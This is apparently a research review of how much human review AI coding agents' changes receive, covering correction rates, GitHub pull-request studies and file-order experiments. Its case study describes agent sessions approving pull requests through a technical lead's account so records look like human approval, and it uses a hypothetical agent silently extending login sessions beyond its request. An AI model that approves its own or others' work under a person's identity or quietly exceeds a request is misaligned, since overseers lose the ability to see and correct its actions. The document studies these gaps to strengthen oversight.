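Corrections seem to be better evidence of checking, since a person has to notice something to object, but they don't always mean that the person read the edits. In the September data, Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts and interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns. The pushback includes reports that something still didn't work, which people can learn by running the program.

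*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared editors with the command line. Its 20,574 sessions came from an updated collection of the published chat histories and most of the first SWE-chat release, so it isn't independent of the other two studies. It used an AI model to identify episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found about 13 per 100 developer messages in editor sessions and 5 per 100 in command-line sessions. Of the editor episodes, 23% involved faulty code and 32% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, compared with 8% and 49% of the command-line episodes.

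The researchers warn against treating the differences between editor and command-line users as effects of the interface. Editor users may object more because they see the code, but the command-line sessions came mostly from later in the study period, and objections became less frequent over time, perhaps because the agents got better. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks. The differences went the same way when the researchers repeated the comparison using only the published chat histories. This makes it less likely that the way the data was collected explains them, but it doesn't account for differences between the users or their work.

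The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as an objection. Most of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, where Baumann and colleagues' method had found pushback in 41% of turns in the first release. The newer study found about 5 episodes per 100 developer messages. It counted each episode once, however many messages it spanned, and a second check by the AI model discarded nearly half of the candidates for weak evidence. The two methods' results differed eightfold on largely the same sessions, so a difference between two products may not mean much unless the researchers counted objections in the same way.

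The study doesn't count silent corrections. If the developer spots the session line and clicks Undo, the chat contains no objection, just as it would if they had never noticed the line. Silent corrections are probably more common in editors, where undoing a change takes one click. Developers most often said they had fixed a failure themselves when the agent had gone beyond the request, as in the password-reset example. They did so in 13% of the cases with a visible resolution, and the researchers suggest that clicking Undo is easier than describing what to reverse.

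In a better test, researchers would put a line like this into one of the edited files, record whether the participant opened that file, and then ask them about the line. Much of the software for this already exists. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research editor, modeled on commercial tools, that logs decisions to accept the agent's code and lets researchers ask participants about code they have just submitted. In the password-reset example, researchers would only need to ask how long a person now stays logged in.

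## How much human review do pull requests from background agents get?

In GitHub's public records, agents' pull requests get rather little human review, and often the only person who looks at one is the person who asked for it. But pull requests written by people in the same repositories don't always get much more. The highest figures for unreviewed agent code depend heavily on which repositories the researchers included and whether they counted the person who asked for the pull request as a reviewer or as an author.

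### From a task to a pull request

Suppose the developer in the password-reset example gives the job to Copilot's cloud agent. According to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, the developer can assign it an issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) or hand over the task from the editor's chat. The agent then edits and tests the code on its own and opens a pull request. If the reviewer comments asking for changes, the agent responds.

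Until March 2026, using GitHub's Copilot cloud agent meant opening a pull request. *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (GitHub, 2026) announced that the agent could instead work on a branch, where the user can read the full diff and ask for corrections before opening a pull request. Even if the user reviews the code carefully at this stage, a researcher who later collects the pull request's comments will see no sign of it.

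The reviewer gets a description, the 240-line diff and the results of any automated checks, though the repository's own checks may not have run yet. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that by default these checks wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows", because they can have access to secrets. This is much like a permission prompt, since the person judges only whether the code is safe to run.

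The diff shows the agent's final changes, but not the approaches it abandoned or the commands it ran. Suppose the agent's test of the reset page kept failing because the session expired halfway through, so the agent made sessions last 30 days. The diff would contain the new line but not the reason for it.

The reason may be in Copilot's session log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, each commit message links to the log, which includes the agent's reasoning. By default, anyone with access to the repository can open it. A reviewer puzzled by the session line could find out where it came from, but they would have to notice it first.

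### What does an 18-minute merge mean?

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses one dataset, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The researchers found these pull requests by searching GitHub for signs such as branch names that begin with `codex/`, Devin's bot account, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Codex produced 90% of the total, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks before the collection ended in June 2025.

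AIDev groups pull requests by product, not by interface. Li and colleagues note that people mainly used Cursor and Claude Code locally at the time, so some of the pull requests came from editor or terminal sessions that someone may have watched.

In popular repositories, accepted pull requests from Codex closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for those written by people. Li and colleagues saw this as a possible gain in efficiency but worried that reviewers weren't being thorough. But accepted pull requests from Copilot took a median of 17.2 hours, more than four times as long as the human ones, which suggests that people don't hurry through everything an agent writes.

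These times run from opening to closing, so they include nights and meetings but not anything the invoker read beforehand. A reviewer could read 240 lines with some care in 18 minutes, and may spend only thirty seconds on a pull request that stays open for 17 hours. Copilot's times also include minutes when the code was unfinished. Li and colleagues found that the agent typically worked for about 13 minutes after opening its pull request, so a reviewer would often have had only five minutes to look at the finished version of a Copilot change that closed in 18.

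The differences between products persisted in a larger version of the dataset. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). The median time to merge or reject a pull request was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

### Comparing agents and people in the same repositories

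*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of those same 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

Nachuma and Zibran found that projects had merged only 71.5% of the pull requests, so some of the unreviewed ones were presumably abandoned or unwanted. But even if none of the unmerged pull requests had been reviewed, at least 46% of the merged ones still had no recorded review.

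The difference between agents' and people's pull requests is much smaller. Duma and colleagues separately examined repositories for which they had both kinds. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| AI only | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People only | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
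| People and AI | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The two rows that involve people add up to 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. In these repositories, a person was about equally likely to take part in reviewing either kind.

Most of the 61% comes from the remaining repositories. By subtraction, 74% of agents' pull requests there had no recorded review, and only about 10% had any human participation. Many of these repositories may have only one active developer, in which case no one else would have reviewed a handwritten change either.

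In the shared repositories, human and agent pull requests differed mainly in whether people reviewed them alongside an AI. People reviewed 16.5% of human pull requests without an AI reviewer, compared with 5.7% of agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues report 25% and 8% because they leave out pull requests that nobody reviewed. People still reviewed agents' pull requests, but their reviews were much more likely to appear alongside comments from an AI.

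### What people write in their comments

People also left different kinds of comments on agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into instructions to an AI agent, commands to other automated systems, and everything else, which they called human review. Human review made up 94% of the comments on pull requests written by people, but 66% of those on agents' pull requests. Instructions to agents made up under 2% of the comments on people's pull requests and 26% of those on agents'.

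An instruction to an agent can also be a review comment, because GitHub tells reviewers to ask its agent for corrections this way. If a reviewer spotted the session line and wrote "@copilot fix the session length, it should be 30 minutes", the comment would count as an instruction, but it would also be useful review. The instructions could therefore mean that people had stopped evaluating code and started operating a tool, or that they were reviewing the code and asking for corrections.

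Counting instructions to agents as human review shrinks the gap between agents' and people's pull requests by about half. Without those instructions, agents' pull requests in the shared repositories received 43 human review comments per 100 pull requests, and people's received 74. With them, the figures are 60 and 75.

The "human review" category includes comments as brief as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed because their data didn't show whether someone had approved it silently.

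GitHub doesn't record when someone reads a pull request without commenting. The developer could read all 240 lines of the password-reset change, restore the 30-minute session in their own commit and merge without comment, and the pull request would still be counted as unreviewed. It would be counted as reviewed if a colleague read only the title and wrote "thanks", even though the 30-day sessions would go live.

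### Fewer merges without review

The share of merged agent pull requests with no recorded human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the Carnegie Mellon University study of practitioners' discussions, also analyzes the histories of 2,860 repositories with both agent and human pull requests, up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026, the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady share of about 14% for human pull requests.

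This makes the AIDev results look rather dated. More than 90% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories come from April to September 2025, which includes the peak in unreviewed merges that the Carnegie Mellon researchers found. The 61% figure, published in May 2026, therefore mostly reflects the spring and summer of 2025.

The median time to merge agents' changes also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. People may have been reading agents' code more carefully, or they may just have had a longer queue of changes to review.

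Some of the early lax review seems to have been selective. Among projects that merged changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human changes barely varied by type. It's fairly sensible to spend less time on a new test than on a bug fix if the pull request contains only what its label suggests, but the session line arrived in a pull request about password resets.

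The repository data don't show why unreviewed merges became rarer. Projects may have introduced review rules, or more cautious projects may have started using agents later. Individual reviewers could still have become less careful, because a project can record more reviews even if each one is less thorough. A pull request counts as human-reviewed if even one person participates, including the person who invoked the agent.

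### Is the invoker an author or a reviewer?

The person who invokes a coding agent could count as the author, because they commissioned the work and answer for it, or as a reviewer, because they are reading code they didn't write. The Carnegie Mellon data shows how much this classification matters. The figures in the table are calculated from each project's merged pull requests, then averaged across projects.

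| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The shares with no review are higher here than the recent 12% and 14%. Every project counts equally however many changes it merges, and the averages include the early months.)

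The share of agents' pull requests that had independent review depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is the author, that person counts, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for people's pull requests. On this reading, agents have made independent review more common. If the agent is only a tool, the person who invoked it is an author checking their own work, and the agents' share drops to 25.4%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* treats both readings as defensible.

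GitHub's approval rule for Copilot fits the second view, since the invoker's approval doesn't count toward the required number. That seems the better choice for a rule meant to bring in another person, but it may undervalue the invoker's review. Someone who wrote the session line by hand would know it was there and probably have a reason for it, so they would learn little from rereading their own diff. An invoker who reads the agent's diff may be seeing the line for the first time, and knows they never asked for it.

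If we count the person who wrote the change, at least two people are recorded as having seen the code in 48.0% of human pull requests, and one person in the rest. For agents' pull requests, the count is two or more people in roughly 21% to 25%, one in about 40%, and none in 34.5%. Some of the people who invoked the agents surely read the code without commenting, and some of the "human" pull requests surely contain AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. Even so, an agent's unreviewed change may lack the one human reader that a person's unreviewed change normally has.

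By this count, if the person who invoked the agent reads the password-reset change properly, it only matches a handwritten change that no one but its author has read. A second reader would still add to the count.

### Whose account opened it?

Whether a pull request has a comment from someone other than its listed author depends on which account opened it. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while a Codex pull request can appear under the name of the developer who invoked the agent. If that developer comments "looks good", the comment comes from someone other than the author on a Copilot pull request, but from the author on a Codex pull request opened from the developer's own account.

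*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDev's pull requests with 174,567 written by people in the same set of repositories. It measured the share of merged pull requests that had received no feedback from any human account other than the one that opened them. The share was 79.0% for agent-assisted changes opened from a person's account, 19.8% for changes written by people alone, and under 2% for changes opened by a bot account.

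It's hard to believe that people reviewed nearly all the pull requests from one kind of agent and ignored most of those from another. Some of the difference may be real, since the products and projects differ, but the counting rule alone would push the figures in this direction, because the invoker's comments count as feedback on a bot's pull request but not on one in the invoker's own name. The Carnegie Mellon analysis could have a milder version of this problem. It looks for threads in which the only person is the pull request's author, so an invoker who comments on a bot's pull request might sometimes be counted as someone else.

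Nobody except the invoker took part in 74.6% of agents' pull requests in the Carnegie Mellon data and 79.0% in *On Autopilot?*. The corresponding figures for people's pull requests are much further apart, at 52.0% and 19.8%. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave small projects as much weight as large ones, while *On Autopilot?* pooled all the pull requests, so busy projects with established review habits probably dominate its figure for people.

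Gao and colleagues also found that contributors with no earlier code in a project got the least feedback on their agent-assisted pull requests. About 87% of their merged agent-assisted pull requests got no feedback, compared with 61% for the contributors who owned the most code. Among pull requests written by people alone, newcomers got more comments and reviews than established contributors. The researchers suggest that newcomers were using agents for easy tasks.

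But strangers can't normally merge their own changes into someone else's project, and these changes were merged after about four hours on average. The researchers didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been owners merging their own work.

Estimates of how often people's pull requests go unreviewed differ by more than a factor of three between studies, so a rate for agents means little without a human rate from the same study. In the first AIDev study, 75% of people's pull requests had no explicit review from a person or a bot, compared with 58% of agents' pull requests.

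### The project matters as much as the product

Pull requests from some products seem to get much more review than those from others. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 agent-assisted pull requests from opening to closing. About 90% of Copilot's entered a review phase, compared with just over half of Devin's and Cursor's. OpenAI's tools had 76.5% of their pull requests go straight to a decision.

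However, a pull request entered the review phase as soon as someone reviewed it or requested a review. Copilot requests a review when it finishes its task, so a high figure for Copilot may partly reflect these requests. It doesn't measure how often anyone responded to them.

The repositories also differed. When Chung and Hassan restricted the data to 34 repositories that used both groups of tools, the contrast in human approval partly reversed. They conclude that review patterns reflect the projects' rules and habits as well as the tools. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which analyzed 11,048 closed agent pull requests, reaches a similar conclusion. Projects more often merged changes from Codex and Cursor without any interaction, while Copilot and Devin tended to be used in repositories with more formal procedures.

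In a few projects, agent pull requests face more scrutiny than human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Someone other than the listed author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agent pull requests and 95% of the human ones. Another account approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. But projects merged only 12% of the agent pull requests that lacked such an approval, compared with 61% of the human ones.

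It follows that about 36% of merged human changes in those repositories had no approval from another account, compared with only 19% of merged agent changes. In one of the repositories, which belongs to the data company Airbyte, human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests themselves. A developer there who wrote the password-reset feature by hand could probably have merged it without anyone else's involvement, while the same code from Devin would usually have needed an approval. But that approval could have come from the person who invoked Devin, because Devin uses a bot account.

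### When one account submits hundreds of changes

Code also gets less review as people submit more of it, whether or not an agent wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and larger organizations with AI projects, up to June 2026. It counts only formal reviews by a person other than the code's author, which is a stricter test than most of the other studies used.

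Excluding accounts that submitted in bulk, about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use passed the test, roughly the same as in early 2024. The pass rate for those with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come from a small number of prolific people rather than AI users in general.

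The low rates were among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Fewer than 30% of their changes had been reviewed by someone else, or about 40% when the researchers looked only at repositories that stayed active throughout. Even in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, only about half of the changes from such accounts had been reviewed by someone else. Agents make it easier to submit that many changes, but reviewers were already struggling to keep up with people who did.

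By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention, which may be right. However, the median regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code. At 46% of the earlier comment rate, that contributor's work would have received about 30% more comments in total. Reviewers may be working as hard as before but covering a smaller share of the code.

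For the password-reset change, this could be worse than a general decline in effort. A reviewer might reach the sixth file if this were the only pull request to read that afternoon, but with twelve to read, they might do the same amount of reading without reaching that file.

### Does less review mean worse code?

So far there's little sign that merged agent code is buggier than merged human code. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

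Agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may have been easier to get right. Projects had also rejected many of the agents' attempts, and reviewers had fixed others. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, reviewers had explicitly helped with 15.4% of the merged changes, by giving feedback or adding their own commits. The rest may have needed no fixes, or may have contained problems that nobody looked for.

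Researchers usually find the changes that introduced bugs by working backwards from later fixes. A 30-day login session would be counted only after someone had noticed and fixed it, so the reset change could be recorded as a clean merge for years.

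## Does a recorded approval show that a person reviewed the change?

An approval does not by itself show that a person reviewed the change. A GitHub approval records which account approved which version of the code, and when. In October 2026 the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup, reported that agents had submitted every approval the lead's account gave to a colleague's pull request over nearly three weeks. GitHub recorded each of them as an ordinary approval by the lead.

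### What an approval contains

If a colleague approves the password-reset change, GitHub stores their account name, the verdict "APPROVED", the time, and the ID of the exact commit. GitHub's developer reference, *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, lists these fields. None of them shows which files the colleague opened or how long they spent. A program that submits a review must include some text when it requests changes, but not when it approves.

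An agent can submit reviews too if it has a credential for somebody's account. The permission that lets it open pull requests also lets it approve them.

Organizations often read much more into approval records than the records show. The highest level of the *Source* track in SLSA, a set of security requirements for software producers, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized. Automation has a separate role, "trusted robot", and an organization may exempt these robots from review for jobs like routine updates. An auditor who takes two account names as proof that two people agreed assumes that each account represents a person.

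### Whose approval counts on GitHub?

A team that requires approvals can accept them from anyone with write access, or require one from a code owner, someone the team has made responsible for the changed files. According to GitHub, the team can also cancel approvals when a later commit changes the diff, or require approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who pushed it. Without either option, a colleague could approve the reset page, the agent could then add the session line, and the old approval would still count.

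GitHub doesn't count a developer's approval of a change they asked Copilot to write, but this rule works only if GitHub identifies Copilot as the author. If an agent opens a pull request through a developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author.

AI reviewers used to be limited to comments. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count as an approval.

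With Copilot approvals turned on, a pull request that needs one approval can get it without any person approving, which satisfies GitHub's rule but not SLSA's. The week before, GitHub's August update *Copilot code review* (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. If Copilot's approval counts on those too, the invoker's review of the password-reset change would not count even if they read all 240 lines, but Copilot's approval of its own code would. Administrators can restrict which file paths Copilot may approve, so they could leave approval of the session settings to people.

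According to GitHub, Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so that users can test new instructions before merging them. An agent's pull request could therefore change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. A similar product, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, has a policy file that can set how many people must approve changes to a path and where Claude may approve. It reads that file from the repository's default branch, presumably so that a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it.

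Copilot's approvals are easy to recognize because, since a November update, its reviews have carried explicit attribution fields that programs can read (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). But when an agent approves a change through a person's account, nothing in the record shows that an agent did it.

### An agent with the technical lead's account

Bashi AI builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its engineering team is a technical lead and two engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data, and planned to use its approval records as evidence that it controlled changes to its code. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe review by a second person, but Bashi AI had chosen that as its control. Every change to the main branch had to pass the required tests and be approved from an account other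 than the author's.

The lead who wrote *Who Approved This?* directed many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through their own GitHub account. The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and associates 657 of them, about 84%, with agents. Only 229 of those had an explicit marker, such as a line crediting an agent. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account. Associating them with agents seems fair, since saved session transcripts show that an agent opened 330 of the 342 that the lead could check.

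One session's job was to review the engineers' pull requests and approve them through the lead's account. From 28 September, that account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from a bot that updates software packages. The lead matched approval commands in the transcripts to GitHub's records and found that agent sessions had submitted all 86 approvals. A hand check of 15 matches found no errors. The agents broke no rules, because the lead had set up the workflow this way.

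From 3 October, the team kept the approval rule on, and all 263 merges into the main branch met it (again excluding the bot's).

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---:|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, through an agent | An engineer's | 71 |
| Total | | 263 |

So 71 merges, or 27%, had no approval except one submitted by an agent. In 57 of them, the engineer's change also had agent markers, which means that agents had both worked on the code and submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one person's work approved by another.

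The 27% mostly reflects how this team divided its work. The engineers' accounts opened 78 of the 263 pull requests, and 71 of those 78 (91%) relied on the lead's account alone. If the engineers had opened more, the overall share would probably have been higher, even with no change in how anyone reviewed.

### Did the approval cover the code that was merged?

An approval is poor evidence of review if the code changed afterwards, so the study tested whether each approval and test run applied to the exact version merged. The approval had to come from an account other than the author's before the merge, be recorded against the pull request's final commit, and be that reviewer's latest decision, with no later cancellation. The required tests had to start, finish and pass on that same commit before the merge. If they had run more than once, only the latest run to start before the merge counted.

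In the password-reset example, if a colleague approved the change before the agent added the session line, that approval would cover only an earlier commit, and the merge would fail the test.

All 263 merges passed, as expected, because GitHub was enforcing the same conditions. The test is more useful for finding merges that weren't subject to enforcement. The test found some from before the rule applied, from times when someone had suspended it, and from branches it didn't cover.

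Passing the test rules out a mismatch between the approved code and the merged code. But the 71 approvals submitted by agents also passed, because the test compares only accounts, commits and times.

Requiring approval of the final version also leads to many repeat approvals. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had replaced the approved one. In 29 of those cases, the later commit only brought in recent changes from the main branch. One engineer called approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged "close to zero effort". That is reasonable, but the approval that counts may then have received less attention than the one GitHub cancelled.

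### Submitting an approval and deciding to approve

When an agent submits an approval, a person may still have made the decision. *Who Approved This?* reports that the lead read some of the changes, decided to accept them and told a session to submit the approval, but left other decisions to sessions instructed to review the code adversarially. The lead kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided to accept each of the 71 changes.

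The other 192 approvals aren't known to reflect human review either. The lead had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer had agents read the code and then checked their findings.

Repository studies of agents' pull requests have the same problem, because they generally use accounts to tell human reviews from machine reviews. The error may be small in public repositories, where agents' accounts are often visible. But if developers have increasingly let agents comment and approve through the developers' own accounts, some of the recent rise in human review could be agents' work.

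### When the engineers thought review mattered

The lead asked both engineers how they reviewed. One said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". That engineer rated the statement about reading and understanding every changed line 3 out of 5, and the other rated it 4. They were less sure that they could tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a pull request, and rated that 2 and 3.

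Both thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed, "green by luck". The other gave the example of trying boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs a program should accept. Reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little.

The session line suggests that both kinds of review are useful. Trying the reset link with unusual inputs would reveal nothing about session length, but comparing the settings file with the company's security policy might. An engineer who only checks an agent's findings would catch the line only if the agent had flagged it.

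GitHub's approval record can also omit a reviewer's conditions. On 16 October one engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged through the lead's account without the fix. If the engineer had requested changes, the approval rule would have blocked both merges.

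### How far can one startup's records go?

Bashi AI is a three-person team, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. The lead directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the study with help from Claude. The two engineers answered questions from their manager, who could quote them, so they may have been reluctant to say they skimmed.

However, even if Bashi AI isn't typical, one case is enough to show that an ordinary-looking approval can come from an agent. The session transcripts support the lead's account, and shortly before an audit, the lead had little to gain from exaggerating how many approvals agents had submitted. But we have no good estimate of how many other companies work this way, and no auditor has ruled on whether approvals like these are acceptable.

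### Giving agents their own accounts

The study's main proposal is to give agents separate identities and reserve approval for people. Separate accounts aren't enough, because an agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The study suggests requiring a code owner's approval and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still review, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. None of this would help if agents kept access to the code owners' accounts.

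The team had tried little of this by the time the lead finished the study in October.

| Proposal | Tried at Bashi AI? |
|---|---|
| Give agents their own accounts, require a person's approval, and let only people change the protection rules | No, but planned before the audit |
| Require someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push | No, but planned before the audit |
| Name the agent session in each review and merge message | No, but planned before the audit |
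| Decide which branches need evidence and apply the rules there | No, but planned before the audit |
| Make merge scripts read the required test result on the final commit | Yes |
| Run the exact-version test on a schedule | Once, for the study |
| Log every change to the protection rules, with who made it and why | Not as proposed |
| Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they rely on | Once, for the study |

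Naming the session would make approvals easier to trace, but an agent that can write the name could enter the wrong one. According to the study, a record of a person's decision is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use.

To give the approvals by hand, the lead would have had to approve about six pull requests per working day. Clicking the button six times takes little effort, but reading the changes could take a lot. One pull request, chosen in the study as close to the median for its group, had 922 changed lines. With separate accounts, an auditor could tell that the lead had approved all six, but not whether the lead had read them.

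## Does the way a diff is laid out change which defects people find?

A reviewer who opens every file in a pull request may still read the last one less carefully than the first. In a 2022 experiment, developers were much less likely to find one planted defect when its file came last, although the code was the same. People also find a smaller share of the defects in large changes. Some researchers want to supplement the diff with a map of the program. Developers who tried one mostly felt they understood their code better, but nobody has yet measured whether these maps help people find more defects.

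### The same defect, first or last

GitHub lists changed files alphabetically by default. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in that list affects whether reviewers find its defects. They wrote a code change spanning five short files, planted defects in the first and last, and asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review it as they normally would. For about half the participants, they swapped the positions of the two defective files by renaming them, so the list still looked alphabetical. They didn't tell participants about the defects beforehand.

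One defect gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation promised 10% off for levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break`, a keyword that stops the program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program doubled the shipping cost for orders to the UK.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
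| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the wrong discount were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the chance of finding a defect divided by the chance of missing it, so the chance of finding it fell by less than 64%. For example, someone with a 60% chance of finding a defect has odds of 1.5. Cutting those odds by 64% leaves 0.54, which is a chance of about 35%.

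The results for the missing `break` went the same way but could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to notice the wrong discount, whereas an experienced programmer can recognize a missing `break` as a familiar pattern. One participant who missed the discount said there wasn't "anything obviously wrong with the code". The explanation is plausible, but with 106 people the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that there are defects whose detection is unaffected by position.

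Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When the researchers revealed the defects afterwards, 73% of participants said that position hadn't affected whether they found the wrong discount. Each had seen only one order, so they had nothing to compare it with. Still, reviewers probably can't reliably notice this effect in themselves.

The five files had 44 to 63 lines each, so the whole change was about as long as the password-reset change. The session line is in the last file. Like the wrong discount, it is valid code that is wrong only because someone wanted something else. It may be easier to spot than the discount, because the diff puts "30 minutes" directly above "30 days". So the percentages in the table don't apply here, but the direction of the effect probably does. If the team had called the file `config` instead of `settings`, it might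 have appeared near the top of the list, and more reviewers might have caught the line.

### Do reviewers follow the list?

Many reviewers follow the order in which files are shown, so a file's position should matter more to them than to reviewers who choose their own order. Bacchelli (2022) cites earlier research in which reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in order. In a separate part of their study, Fregnan and colleagues examined pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they adjusted for the size of each file's changes and whether the file was a test.

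*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt et al., 2025) examined the order in which reviewers wrote their comments on 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the comments departed from alphabetical file order at least once. Those reviewers also commented on a larger share of the files. Choosing their own route may have made them more thorough, but some of the link is mechanical, because commenting on more files gives a reviewer more chances to depart from the order. The order of comments may also differ from the order of reading, since people can read everything first and comment afterwards.

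Developers seem to dislike the default alphabetical order. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet*, and only 10.2% thought it was the best order. About 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Most participants in the experiment denied that position had affected them, so people may find it easier to believe that order affects reviews in general than that it affected one they just finished.

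### A weak pattern in 182 projects

In September 2026 the same team published *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which tracked what happened after review to files from 330,343 merged pull requests in 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fail". Among files changed again, the share with a hidden bug rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed 30th.

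This agrees with the experiment's result but supports it only weakly. The correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.02, and nobody assigned files to positions at random. Files with names late in the alphabet may differ from the rest, since many projects keep their code in a folder called `src` and their tests in one called `tests`. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes large changes with small ones. A later fix may also have nothing to do with what the earlier reviewer saw, which probably helps explain why more than half of the files count as having a "hidden bug".

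However, a strong effect on reviewers could produce only a weak pattern in these records. Suppose that one file in ten contains a defect a reviewer could find, and that reviewers find 61% of such defects in first files and 36% in last files, as they did with the wrong discount. They would then miss a defect in 3.9% of first files and 6.4% of last files. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is smaller than the one Rahman and colleagues observed, and it would be hard to separate from the other reasons people fix code.

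The study also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a six-file change has about 31% lower odds of a comment than one in a two-file change. But pull requests with ten files had a lower rate of later fixes (35.1%) than those with two or three (over 60%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, though they don't recommend aiming for ten files. The measure is rough, so the dip may well be an artifact of the data.

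### Why do people miss more in large changes?

The clearest evidence on change size comes from a 2017 online experiment, reported in Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty people, nearly all of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones. They knew they were looking for defects and had no time limit. The speeds in this table are calculated from the average times.

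| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Lines per hour | Defects found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 min | 220 | 59% |
| Large, mostly reorganized code | 490 | 23.9 min | 1,230 | 35% |
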